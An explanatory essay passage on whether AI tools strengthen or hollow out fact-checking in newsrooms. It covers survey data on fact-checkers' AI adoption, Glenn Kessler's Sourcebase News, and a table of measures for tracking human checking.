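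Newsweek's case shows that institutions can weaken their own checking without AI. It also supports the argument for AI in newsrooms. Software that compared the final page with the edited draft, or with ordinary medical advice, would probably have flagged the carrot error just before publication, when no human checker was left to read the page. AI may restore some of the checking lost at publishers that have already dismissed their checkers.

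The recent failures at The New York Times and the Sacramento Bee are weak evidence that AI weakens human checking, because they don't show that editors at either paper used to look up quotations and stopped when AI arrived. In most newsrooms and on social media, there is little human checking for AI to displace. The risk is greatest at the few magazines that still telephone sources and at the organisations that investigate new claims.

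### Supervising the machines

Caulfield expects fact-checkers to thrive, and predicts that by mid-2027 all of them will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. He thinks this will be good for society because it will finally have a tool that can keep up with the amount of false material online.

Caulfield's deadline is too early if taken literally. In 2025, 53.3 per cent of the organisations in the IFCN's survey had built AI into their work, and many of those used it only for research or translation. The obstacles they named included cost (48.9 per cent) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5 per cent). One organisation in seven had a budget of 20,000 dollars or less. Asked about the next three years, 73 per cent expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8 per cent expected it to lead, down from 12.9 per cent a year earlier. They answered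 nine months before Caulfield's prediction, and AI has improved a great deal since. For photographs and recurring hoaxes, his deadline may be too early by only a year or two.

Supervision takes time too. If a person needs ten minutes to validate each of the 82 checks that Caulfield's agent made overnight, the batch takes nearly 14 hours. A fact-checker who runs the agent every night will soon have more checks than anyone can validate, and will have to choose between publishing fewer and reading them less carefully. Caulfield's forecast also depends on somebody paying the supervisors, which the recent cuts make doubtful.

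Glenn Kessler wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker column for nearly 15 years and left in July 2025. In October 2026 he and the journalist Ron Suskind launched Sourcebase News with the company Sourcebase, whose software searches large collections of documents. Kessler (2026) writes in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* that only part of the outlet's output starts as an AI draft. Each night AI drafts a report on what Donald Trump has posted on Truth Social after 9 p.m., drawing on an archive of 34,000 earlier posts and 7,000 videos. An editor then verifies the claims, adds context and decides what to publish. Reporters write the investigations themselves and use the software to find evidence. One of the first covered a little-noticed FBI inquiry into threats against Jeffrey Epstein's victims, which a reporter found in public documents.

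Kessler calls this "AI on a leash". The division of labour suits the material because the posts and the archive are both on record, and the editor can open each one in seconds. Kessler accepts that finding a document doesn't establish the truth, since people can lie in sworn testimony. He says the venture will create jobs for journalists, and it did give work to a fact-checker whose newspaper had dropped his column. But he has a stake in its success, and the outlet is only a few weeks old, so it has no record of errors and corrections to judge it by.

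### Signs to watch for

An institution that wants to know whether AI is strengthening or weakening its checking has to start measuring that checking before it adopts AI, or at least before it cuts staff. The most direct measure is the number of calls and messages per article to people who could confirm or deny its claims, excluding people whose contact details came from the writer. A drop is a warning sign unless other independent checks have replaced those calls and messages.

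Another measure is the share of known errors that staff catch before publication. Suppose a magazine's staff catch 45 errors in a year, and readers or people in the stories point out 15 afterwards. The staff's share is 75 per cent. If the staff catch 85 with AI and outsiders again point out 15, the share rises to 85 per cent. But if those 15 included one invented quotation before AI and four after, the magazine has become worse at catching fabrication, even though it catches more minor errors such as misspellings. Calling some sources after publication, as Lucas Graves suggested, would also turn up errors that nobody reports.

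It is easy to record how often checkers overrule the software. If tests show that the software is wrong on 5 per cent of statements and checkers overrule it on only 0.5 per cent, they are correcting at most a tenth of its mistakes.

| What to count | Sign of strengthening | Sign of hollowing out |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to people the writer did not suggest | Steady or rising | Falling, with no other independent check instead |
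| Who finds serious errors first | Staff | Readers and people in the stories |
| How often checkers overrule the software | About as often as tests show it to be wrong | Almost never |
| Errors that checkers find on days without the software | As many as before | Fewer each year |
| Claims that nobody else has checked | A steady or growing share of the work | Mostly repeats of old fact-checks |
| Hours that the software saves | Staff spend them on calls and new claims | Managers cut them from the budget |

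The last row can give the earliest warning, because managers' plans for the saved hours appear in a budget before any reader has found a mistake.
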